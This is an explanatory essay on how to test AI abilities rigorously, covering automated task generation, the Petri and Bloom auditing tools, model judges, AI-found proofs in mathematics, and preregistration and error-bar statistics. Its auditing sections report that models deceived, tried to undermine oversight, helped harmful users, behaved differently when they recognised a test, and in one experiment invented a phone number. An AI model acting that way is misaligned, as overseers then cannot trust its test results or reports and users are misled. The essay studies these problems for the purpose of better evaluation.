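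Lu and colleagues also gave all 1,330 tasks to Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, with the same instructions and scoring. It did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks with many steps, but the gap was narrower in creative writing. Used this way, the collection is a benchmark, but not a neutral one, because the scientist had adjusted the difficulty to suit GPT-4o.

### Probing for bad behaviour

Automated Capability Discovery asks for a single answer to each task. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is closer to Bubeck's conversations because the examining model follows up. It is meant to find bad behaviour rather than abilities. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore, and a model called the auditor acts it out over many turns, playing the users and simulating the tools that the tested model tries to use. A judge model then reads the transcript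 and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

In its first demonstration, Anthropic used 111 of these instructions on 14 leading models and found, among other things, deception, attempts to undermine human oversight, and cooperation with people who wanted to cause harm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s AI safety tool Petri uses autonomous agents to study model behavior* (2025) reported that Petri had found problems in every model. That sounds damning, but it would be surprising if it hadn't. If a model misbehaves in just 3% of situations, the chance that at least one of 111 independent tests catches it is

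$$1-0.97^{111}\approx 0.97$$

To compare models, or to decide whether one is safe enough, researchers need to know how often the behaviour occurs and how bad it is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool for measuring this. The researcher names a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios that might bring it out. According to Rubinlake's *Bloom Assess*, it first analyses the researcher's description and example transcripts. Anthropic presents these tools partly as an answer to contamination, because when old tests leak, generating new ones is much quicker than writing them by hand.

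Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure four behaviours in 16 models. They report that its scores correlated strongly with their own hand labels, and that it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The second check is particularly good because the right answer is known in advance. A strong correlation doesn't by itself show that the scores match human judgments, because a judge that scored every transcript two points more leniently than people did would still correlate perfectly with them.

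Anthropic has used Petri in its safety assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company no longer runs the project, and The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance* lists Meridian Labs as the current steward.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that detects a test may behave better, as people often do when they know someone is watching, and there is now fairly direct evidence of this. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during each simulated conversation and a judge score the conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus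 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

One complaint, from cheema, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or even in which direction. The model may have behaved better because it suspected a test, in which case Anthropic's tests make it look safer than it is, or worse because it thought that nothing was at stake.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose auditors find misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and suppose the model behaves perfectly in the 43% where awareness shapes its choices. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 57%, where the rate is

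$$\frac{0.02}{0.57}\approx 3.5\%$$

If the two groups of scenarios are otherwise alike, the true rate is a bit less than double the measured one. But they may well differ. Scenarios that are unusually likely to elicit harmful behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise as tests, and then the correction would be too small.

One remedy is to make the tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) included changes meant to make the simulations more realistic, and it added 70 new scenarios. Kapoor and colleagues instead told their agent that it was being tested. They argued that capable models will increasingly recognise tests anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so, whether or not it thought the task was a test.

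This is right about successes but less so about failures, since an agent that fails might have been able to do better. It also doesn't apply to what the researchers learned about the agent's behaviour. They suspect the agent may have invented the phone number because they had told it they would count its requests for help. So the experiment is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could publish an app, but less clear evidence of how readily it would invent a phone number for an ordinary customer.

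### When the judge is a model too

A model can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but its marks are useful only if they are right. Lu and colleagues checked theirs with a large survey, in which people saw each task and GPT-4o's answer. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare their verdicts with the judge's, the researchers used a measure called F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

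Here $P$ is the share of answers the judge passed that people also passed, and $R$ is the share of answers people passed that the judge also passed. The result was 0.86. The judge wrongly passed more answers than it wrongly failed, so $P$ must be below 0.86. This means people would have failed more than 14% of the answers the judge passed.

Agreement was lowest on the tasks that people rated very difficult. A judge would be most useful on these tasks, because people find them hard to mark too. But the survey is also least informative here. The participants came from an online recruitment service, so when they disagreed with GPT-4o, GPT-4o may sometimes have been right.

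A more serious worry is that a judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. If GPT-4o misunderstands something, it may set a task that rests on the misunderstanding, answer it accordingly and mark the answer correct. More tasks won't fix this. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of its answers right and the judge passes a share $m$ of the wrong ones. Its measured score is then

$$a+(1-a)m$$

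Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If the judge passes 10% of the first model's mistakes but 50% of the second's, because it would have made the same mistakes as the second, the first scores 82% and the second 90%. Running ten times as many tasks would make these scores more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. The survey can't be used to measure how large this effect was for GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote all the answers in it. A better test would have the same judge mark another model's answers as well, and compare both sets of marks with human verdicts.

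Two of the examples that Lu and colleagues printed show how easily a grading mistake can go unnoticed. They present one as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. GPT-4o had to describe an object whose front view was a square base, 4 units on each side, with a triangular top 3 units high. The side view was 5 units tall, including the triangle. If the front view contains a 4-by-4 square, the object is 7 units tall from the front and 5 from the side, which is impossible. If 4 units is the width and depth of the base, the object is a block 2 units high with a pyramid on top. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid, gave its height as 3 units from base to apex and 5 in total, and never mentioned a block.

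The other example is supposed to be a failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to take "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", reverse the order of the words, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer began with "Dog", which most people would call a mistake. But after the second step the sentence no longer contains "dog" in lower case, so a program following the steps literally would give the same answer. Readers in 2023 argued similarly over how much credit to give GPT-4's disputed proof. Automation hasn't removed the reasons for such arguments, but people are less likely to have them when there are 1,330 tasks.

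Model judges had a harder task in the research experiment, where the agents could send their drafts to several AI reviewers. One reviewer had only the finished paper and a conference review form, and it never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, but listed them alongside a lot of minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

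Kirgis and colleagues warn against concluding that the stricter reviewers were good judges, because both papers were bad. A program that rejected everything would have agreed with the human experts just as well. Testing whether an AI reviewer can recognise good research requires giving it some good papers.

### Compared with the probing of 2023

| | Microsoft team | App Store experiment | Automated Capability Discovery |
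|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tasks | The researchers, as they went along | The researchers, before the run | GPT-4o or another model |
| How many tasks | Unknown; a selection appeared in the report | 1 | 1,330, from 5,000 rounds |
| Published record | Selected exchanges | The agent's full log | Code and evaluation logs |
| Who judged the results | The researchers | Apple, then the researchers | A program or a model, checked by a survey |

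The newer methods make it much harder to hide failures through the choice of tasks. Kapoor and colleagues committed to one task and would have had little to show if it had gone wrong. Lu and colleagues still picked striking examples by hand, but readers can look up the tasks that were left out.

Automation does less to ensure that a task is new. The filter in Automated Capability Discovery compares each proposal with the tasks already in the collection, not with the subject's training data. A scientist model's proposals also draw on its own training data, which probably overlaps a lot with the subject's. Lu and colleagues searched online for the 17-clue riddle and didn't find it, which gave them about as much assurance that it was new as Bubeck had about his unicorn. Unpublished research questions are much more likely to be new, but they are scarce, and each one can be used only until its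 paper comes out.

Record keeping has improved so much that the records are now too long for a person to read. *Transect* (2026) describes the log of one run from the research series, in which the main agent used its tools 554 times and started 79 subagents. Together they produced 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading all of it would take a person about 650 hours, or about four months of full-time work, assuming three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The subagents produced 89% of the text, so someone who read only the main agent's part would miss most of what happened.

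Researchers therefore use models to search the logs, but a model can overlook things in a log just as it can in an answer. The App Store team says there may be more to find in its own logs. Readers of Sparks of AGI could not look for a missed phone number, because the Microsoft team never published the exchanges it left out.

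## Is the discovery of new knowledge a better test?

In March 2023, Bubeck told Microsoft Research that a new theorem would be an unambiguous demonstration, and he thought it plausible that a later model would produce one. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis with concepts no person could understand. The proof would be in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. Something close to this happened in November 2026, with Anthropic's Claude instead of GPT-5.

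### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ where the sum itself makes no sense. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann observed that the places where this function equals zero govern how the prime numbers are spread out. He thought it very likely that all the zeros that matter have real part exactly 1/2. If none of them has a real part above some number $\theta$, then the count of primes below $x$ differs from its predicted value by roughly $x^\theta$ at most.

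For over 160 years, nobody could prove an error bound with any $\theta$ below 1. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model proved one with $\theta = 7/8$ in October 2026. That allows an error of about 32 billion in the count of primes below a trillion, compared with about a million under the Riemann hypothesis.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had found a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only Lean code. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second without stopping.

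The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on November 21, after a day of checking. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, and experts had already vetted its wording of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the result. Two of those checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

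Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran another set of checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden assumption. The proof also covers a more general version of the hypothesis, for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. The new proof passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

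This was the most famous of many results in that half-year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

### What a discovery rules out

Most of the objections to the Microsoft examples, including those about memory and failed attempts, don't apply to a new proof. Readers argued over how much credit to give GPT-4 for an unexplained step, whereas Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. Outsiders can't access the internal models Alpöge used, just as they couldn't access the early GPT-4, but they can check the proof without the models.

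Using an open problem only partly protects against answers from memory, because the full answer can't be in the training data but the ideas may well be. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding a favourite trick of his, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians also get by on a few tricks each. By that standard, using a known method where nobody had thought to try it is ordinary mathematical research, not the kind of copying that worried Bubeck's team.

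Lean can also certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. One of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős asks about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third reading is still open. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, most open problems have no settled formal wording. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release four days later, 42% had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen.

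### How much people helped

A proof checker can verify that a proof is correct, but not who came up with it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, a professional number theorist, who described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Although it doesn't affect whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, his guidance of at least the early work matters to anyone using the proof as a test of Claude.

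An earlier and smaller result has a clearer account of who did what. In August, Claude produced a partial result about the zeros after someone had asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, but also credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. "Guiding" could mean typing "keep going" or supplying the key idea. Readers need the prompts to tell which, and OpenAI published prompts for only ten of its October proofs.

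The obvious remedy is to give a model an open problem and leave it alone. This also makes it possible to count the failures.

### The missing denominator

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls AI's results in research mathematics up to July 2026 an existence proof. That is fair, but outsiders didn't know how many attempts had failed. The mathematician Terence Tao raised this problem in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in August, at under $2,000 each, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

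OpenAI's October release was better in this respect. According to Leech and colleagues, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to 9%. Only 63% of those are full solutions, so the rate of full solutions is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Rates like these depend heavily on which problems OpenAI chose.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took that choice away from the developers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each had to be interesting enough that a person who settled it could publish in a high-level journal. Bloom had earlier criticised people for using the website as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and needed only standard techniques. In this test, a model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a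 budget of $300 and 72 hours, and has to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. Each success cost about $10,000, including failures, which is not much for an important theorem.

| Problems | Who or what solved them | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI's model, some only in part | 372 | 9% |
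| 68 chosen by Bloom | GPT-6 Astra, one $300 attempt each | 2 | 3% |
| The same 68 | GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | 5 | 7% |
| The same 68 | Anyone, by October 29 | 17 | 25% |
| The 100 that papers mention most | Anyone, in six months | 32 | 32% |

The count of 17 comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, and includes many of OpenAI's October results. The shares differ so much because the 3% is what one model solved alone on a small budget, while the 25% is what everyone together solved in under three months with any amount of money, help and repetition. The 25% is therefore not a model's success rate, and neither is djbinder's 32%. But in both cases the unsolved problems stay on a public list, so nobody can improve the figure by not reporting failures. Ranking problems by mentions guards against this well if the mentions date from before the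 solutions, because people talk a lot about a problem that has just been solved.

The ranking also shouldn't come from anyone with a stake in the result. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems. ProofAtlas produced that list, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by having language models, including OpenAI's, compare problems in pairs and judge which was more important. The current edition is dated October 6, the day of the release. The list is a useful catalogue, but Bloom's is a better denominator for calculating the share of open problems solved.

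Fixed rules can exclude a result that anyone choosing examples for a press release would have led with. The first problem on Erdős's list, from 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection of members has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that for $n$ numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. GPT-6 Astra disproved this during the benchmark run by showing that, however small the fraction, some set's largest number is below that fraction of $2^n$. But the run had gone over budget because Epoch AI had to guess the unreleased model's prices, and this disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

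They also made many more attempts with bigger budgets, bringing the total cost to more than $220,000. GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It settled three more in some attempts but not others. On 56 of the rest, 172 completed attempts produced nothing. So luck doesn't explain the model's two official successes or most of its failures. The six disproofs of the first conjecture appear to contain three distinct arguments, which makes it unlikely that the model was recalling one it had read.

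### Fields without a proof checker

A proof checker does more than make the results trustworthy. It lets a system fail cheaply. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a thousand tries. With Lean, it can make a thousand tries and keep the one that passes. In a field where reviewers wrongly accept 1% of bad answers, the same thousand tries yield about one good answer and ten bad ones that got through. The chance that an accepted answer is right is then

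$$\frac{1}{1+999\times 0.01}\approx 9\%$$

The model is equally able in both cases, but in the second its discoveries are nearly worthless until somebody sorts them. Mathematics may therefore be close to the best case for AI discovery, and success there is weak evidence about fields such as history or medicine. The AI research papers that reviewers rejected in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also suggest this, although the model that wrote them was weaker than those behind the November proof.

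However, the mathematics involves more than searching for checkable objects. In August, Gowers (2026) noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models also find proofs of difficult statements, and rejected the idea that they mostly find counterexamples, where a computer can try huge numbers of candidates. Later figures support him. Counterexamples make up 21% of OpenAI's October results, and djbinder found that among the 300 most-mentioned problems they account for a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's.

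Gowers also argued that models couldn't yet be better than all people at all aspects of mathematics because, given their speed, they would already have produced many more results. A flood of results came within two months, but all of them still answer questions that people had asked, and no checker can be used to judge whether a question was worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that working out what the crucial lemmas should be is often much harder than proving them.

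Human judges can grade discoveries that an automated checker can't. The First Proof project uses research questions whose answers are known to the people who wrote them but haven't been published. In its second round, thirty expert referees reviewed 39 written solutions without knowing who had produced them. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven of the ten questions right. The referees could also assess novelty and clarity, which Lean doesn't check. But someone has to recruit referees again for each new system, and the method needs experts willing to withhold their own results. Other sciences could in principle use it wherever a finding can be kept secret for a few months.

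### A proof that nobody understands

Bubeck asked in 2023 what it would mean if a model proved the Riemann hypothesis in a way no person could follow. "I guess it is proven," he said, "but is that really what we human beings wanted?"

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would provide some new knowledge even if nobody understood it. Mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", and the proof would establish all of their conclusions.

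Understanding the proof takes longer. Within two days of the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to it, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and some results about Dirichlet characters, then reduces the inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. For those, a reader still has to trust the Lean code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gave a practical reason for doing this kind of work when he discussed OpenAI's October papers. He had no doubt that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. He accepted that people who were happy to leave the understanding to AI models as well could do so.

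Bubeck suspected that explaining the proof, and not the proof itself, "might be the real test of intelligence". He had always considered explanation and discussion central to intelligence, and a Lean file offers neither. Teaching number theorists the proof well enough for them to prove something new with it would be harder to fake than a conversation about a unicorn. For now, people still do much of the explaining. While trying to understand GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture, which used sequences of matrices, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, regular grids of points in space, and found it easier to see why the disproof works.

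## What would a rigorous version require?

Few abilities can be checked by a program the way Lean checks proofs. No program can confirm that a model reasons about shapes, so researchers who want to claim that it does need a test whose result could have contradicted them. Psychologists and medical researchers developed most of the methods for such tests long ago, and others have since adapted them to language models.

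Researchers first explore freely and log every attempt. They then turn their best observation into a precise claim, fix the rules of a test, run it on new items, and publish everything, including the failures. Bubeck's unicorn test is a good example because the original was so informal. All figures in the redesigned version below are hypothetical.

### Explore freely and keep the log

Bubeck's approach suits this stage. An examiner can reword prompts, drop dull tasks and follow up on anything odd, as long as software saves every prompt and answer along with the exact version of the model. Without these records, nobody can tell afterwards how many failures came before a success. Kapoor and colleagues recommend releasing such logs so that outsiders can verify the results and look for what the researchers missed.

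Language models make it very easy to hide failed attempts, even from oneself. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, imagine a researcher who has a model read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after a treatment. The first prompt shows no effect. The researcher rewords it, changes the output format and adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, until one combination gives a significant result, and then reports only that combination. This is p-hacking, or trying analyses until one reaches statistical significance. It is hard to catch here because anyone who reruns the published combination on the same model may well get the same answer.

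Exploratory results are acceptable if they are labeled as exploratory. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with vision models, calls an analysis exploratory if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, and post hoc if the authors formulated the tested statement after seeing the result. The unicorn test was exploratory by this definition, and it would have been fine to present it that way.

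### Turn the best observation into a claim

The claim that "GPT-4 understands what a unicorn is" is too vague for a test to disprove. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that such vagueness is common in formal tests too. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Bean and colleagues recommend defining precisely what a benchmark measures and listing what the definition leaves out. Kapoor and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to be specific about what they are measuring and what it implies. Both recommendations guard against claiming a broad ability on the basis of a narrow result.

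For the unicorn test, a testable claim might be that the model's success rate at drawing familiar objects in TikZ falls by at most 15 percentage points when the objects must be turned 90 degrees clockwise instead of upright. Success means a recognisable picture in the requested position. A larger drop would refute the claim. Rotation is a good choice because GPT-4 did badly on counterfactual variants of this kind.

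The upright drawings matter as much as the rotated ones. Bean and colleagues warn that a model can fail a test because it lacks a skill the researchers weren't trying to measure, such as following a strict output format. A model that writes broken TikZ code will fail at both versions, so its poor coding won't look like a problem with rotation. Comparing upright and rotated drawings of the same object also accounts for some objects being harder to draw than others, as a bicycle is harder than a house.

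Even a clear success would only support a claim about rotated drawings. To say anything about spatial reasoning, researchers would need several different tests of it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two criteria that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Scores on tests of the same ability should be correlated (convergent validity), and they should be less correlated with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For language models, discriminant validity is harder to show than convergent validity. Krakauer found that scores on very different benchmarks are correlated, so a model that does well on rotated drawings will probably do well on law exams too.

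de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, make the same case for using several tasks, and their results include a nice illustration. They gave six open models a standard memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. The models repeated lists of 50 almost perfectly. But when they had to repeat the digits backwards, the smaller models began to slip on lists of more than 15 to 20. A researcher who ran only the forward test would have reported a superhuman memory and missed the weakness in using it.

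### Fix the rules in advance

Researchers preregister a study by writing down the hypothesis, tasks, scoring and analysis before they collect the data, and saving a dated copy they can't change. This stops them from adjusting the rules once they know which rules would help. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out that this danger is especially serious with language models, because most of the criteria are written in ordinary language, which is easy to reword. Its registration included the exact prompts, the criteria for passing and the scripts that judged the answers. The software also checked the model's version after every call and stopped if it had changed.

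A registration for the unicorn test would specify:

- the version of the model, and the exact wording of the prompts
- the list from which someone will draw the objects, and the number of objects and attempts
- a ban on TikZ's own command for rotating a picture
- what happens when the code doesn't run (it counts as a failure)
- the questions for the graders, and how their answers become a score
- the calculation, and which results would confirm or refute the claim
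- when the test stops

The last item is easy to overlook. Suppose rotation makes no difference, but the researchers check their results after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. They will report a false effect about 14% of the time, even if they do each check correctly, because each check is another chance for a false positive.

Minor scoring choices can change a result, as shown by *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out medical information that a patient needs. *IatroBench* registered a plan to average the responses within each scenario and exclude empty ones, but its analysis counted responses individually and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones an omission score of 4. Under the registered rules, the effect is significant for five of the six models and falls just short of significance for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). The paper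 includes a table comparing every registered analysis with the one actually run, so readers can judge how much the changes matter.

Registrations also vary in how much they prove. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) discloses that "pre-registered" means the authors saved their predictions in their own project files with a timestamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A hash makes edits detectable, but it can't rule out that someone saved five different predictions and later showed only the right one. A public registry makes such selective reporting much harder.

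A more basic difficulty is that a researcher could run the whole test on an available language model, then register the study and present the results as if they came afterwards. In a drug trial, the data don't exist at registration because the participants haven't taken the drug yet. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the study and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody outside its developer could have tried before registration.

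They tested this idea with 11 ways of prompting 20 models on two tasks that had no real effect to find. One task was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before the public had such models. The other was to say which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when nothing had happened in between. In 67 cases, a prompting method produced a false effect on one model, and in 49 of these it did not produce one on the next. They also registered their own study in March 2026. Seven of the methods had produced a false effect on the last model before that date, and six of those seven did not produce one on the first eligible model after it. A researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for a new model.

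These figures probably make the method look more powerful than it is. In the diary task, anything from 53% upwards counted as a false effect, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often in about 31% of runs of 100 flips. Many of the effects may have been luck, which any fresh data would have exposed. That is still a good reason to insist on fresh data, but waiting for the next model works best when the model is only an instrument, as it is for someone studying diets. Bubeck's team wanted to know about GPT-4, which they couldn't have learned about by testing its successor. Testing a claim about one particular model requires new test items instead.

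### Test it on new items

A rigorous version would leave out the unicorn drawing task. The researchers already know how the model draws the unicorn and based their claim on that drawing, so including it would count the same evidence twice. The task has also been famous since 2023, so descriptions of it are surely in any recent model's training data.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' statements about themselves, is a good example of exploring on one set of data and confirming on another. It developed its methods on the first set, then recorded 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, and the wording it would use if a claim failed, before scoring the reserved data once. Nine of the 13 outcomes matched the predictions exactly. If the study had been published after the first stage, readers could not have known which nine to rely on.

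For the drawing test, someone outside the team could choose 60 objects at random from a long list of familiar things with an obvious top, after the team has registered its plan. The team then couldn't try the objects out beforehand or pick the ones that suit its claim. The result would also apply to the whole list, not just to the kind of objects that occur to the researchers. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks used any random sampling, while 27% took at least some of their items from whatever was easily available.

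Before the real run, the team should do a dry run with other objects, as Kapoor and colleagues advise. This could reveal whether the software that turns TikZ code into pictures lacks a component, which would make good drawings fail.

The model then draws each object five times upright and five times rotated, each time in a new session, for a total of 600 drawings. Each of the five attempts could also use a different wording of the request, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing that happens to work well. De Langis and colleagues use 30 versions of each prompt, combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts.

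### Why the object is the unit of analysis

Suppose the model succeeds at 85% of the upright drawings and 55% of the rotated ones, a drop of 30 points. The 600 drawings provide less evidence than 600 independent trials would, because five drawings of the same object are likely to have similar results. If the model doesn't know how to turn a teapot on its side, it may fail all five times, and the fifth failure adds little to the first four. If all five attempts always turned out the same, the 600 drawings would contain no more information than 120.

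The solution is to calculate one number for each object and analyse those. For object $i$, let $d_i$ be the share of upright drawings that succeed minus the share of rotated ones that do. A teapot with five successes upright and two rotated has $d_i = 1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$. The average of the 60 values is the overall drop. If their standard deviation is 0.35, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{60}} \approx 0.045$$

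and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 9 points, either way. The drop is therefore somewhere between 21 and 39 points. Since the whole interval is above 15, the result refutes the registered claim. Someone who treated the 600 drawings as independent would have got an interval of about 7 points either way, and would have been more confident than the evidence justified.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the general method. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked, and he warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question. Questions can also come in groups, such as several about the same passage of text. For a single score, Miller corrects the ordinary standard error as follows:

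$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $n$ is the number of questions. The added term is large when a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the correction tripled the standard error.

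The same thing could happen with the drawings. If 20 of the 60 objects are four-legged animals and the model can't place rotated legs correctly, those 20 drawings are closer to one piece of evidence than to 20. The researchers should then group them and use the clustered formula on the differences.

Miller also shows how to choose between more objects and more attempts. The variance of $d_i$ has two parts, one from real differences between objects ($\omega^2$) and one from luck within each object ($\sigma^2$). Only the second shrinks with the number of attempts $K$:

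$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma^2/K}{n}}$$

With $\omega^2 = 0.0725$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, which together give the standard deviation of 0.35 for five attempts, the options look like this.

| Objects | Attempts per version | Total drawings | 95% interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 120 | 14 points |
| 60 | 5 | 600 | 9 points |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 8 points |
| 120 | 5 | 1,200 | 6 points |
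| 300 | 1 | 600 | 6 points |

Testing new objects is a better use of effort than making more attempts at the old ones. The best argument for five attempts per object is that they separate objects the model never gets right from those it sometimes gets right, which a single attempt can't do.

Sixty objects would be plenty to detect a drop as large as the one Wu and colleagues found in GPT-4's drawings, but too few to reliably detect a small one. By Miller's formula, a test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 13 points. Having the same chance of detecting a 5-point drop would take about 385 objects. So finding no significant drop with sixty objects would be weak evidence that there isn't one. To confirm that rotation lowers the score by at most 15 points, the whole confidence interval has to be below 15, so the measured drop can't be more than about 6 points.

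The interval is only approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives intervals that are too narrow for small tests. In simulations with 100 right-or-wrong questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails if the model gets everything right, because every $d_i$ is then zero and so is the standard error, which implies certainty that rotation never matters. Yet finding no gaps in 60 objects is compatible with a gap on up to about 5% of all objects. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for simple right-or-wrong scores, the Wilson interval. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

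### Graders who don't know the condition

If graders know which drawings the model was supposed to rotate, they may grade those more strictly or more leniently. Altmeyer and colleagues' warning about confirmation bias applies to anyone who knows which result would be more interesting. The usual remedy is for graders to score each answer without knowing which condition it came from.

Blinding the graders is tricky because a house lying on its side reveals the condition. A program could get around this by rotating every finished picture by a random amount before anyone sees it. Graders pick the object from the list, or "none of these", and mark which way its top is pointing. The program then undoes the rotation and checks whether the model put the top where the prompt asked. The graders never see the prompt and don't have to judge whether a drawing is "good".

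Two people should grade every drawing independently, so that the researchers can measure how well they agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever the drawings look like. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

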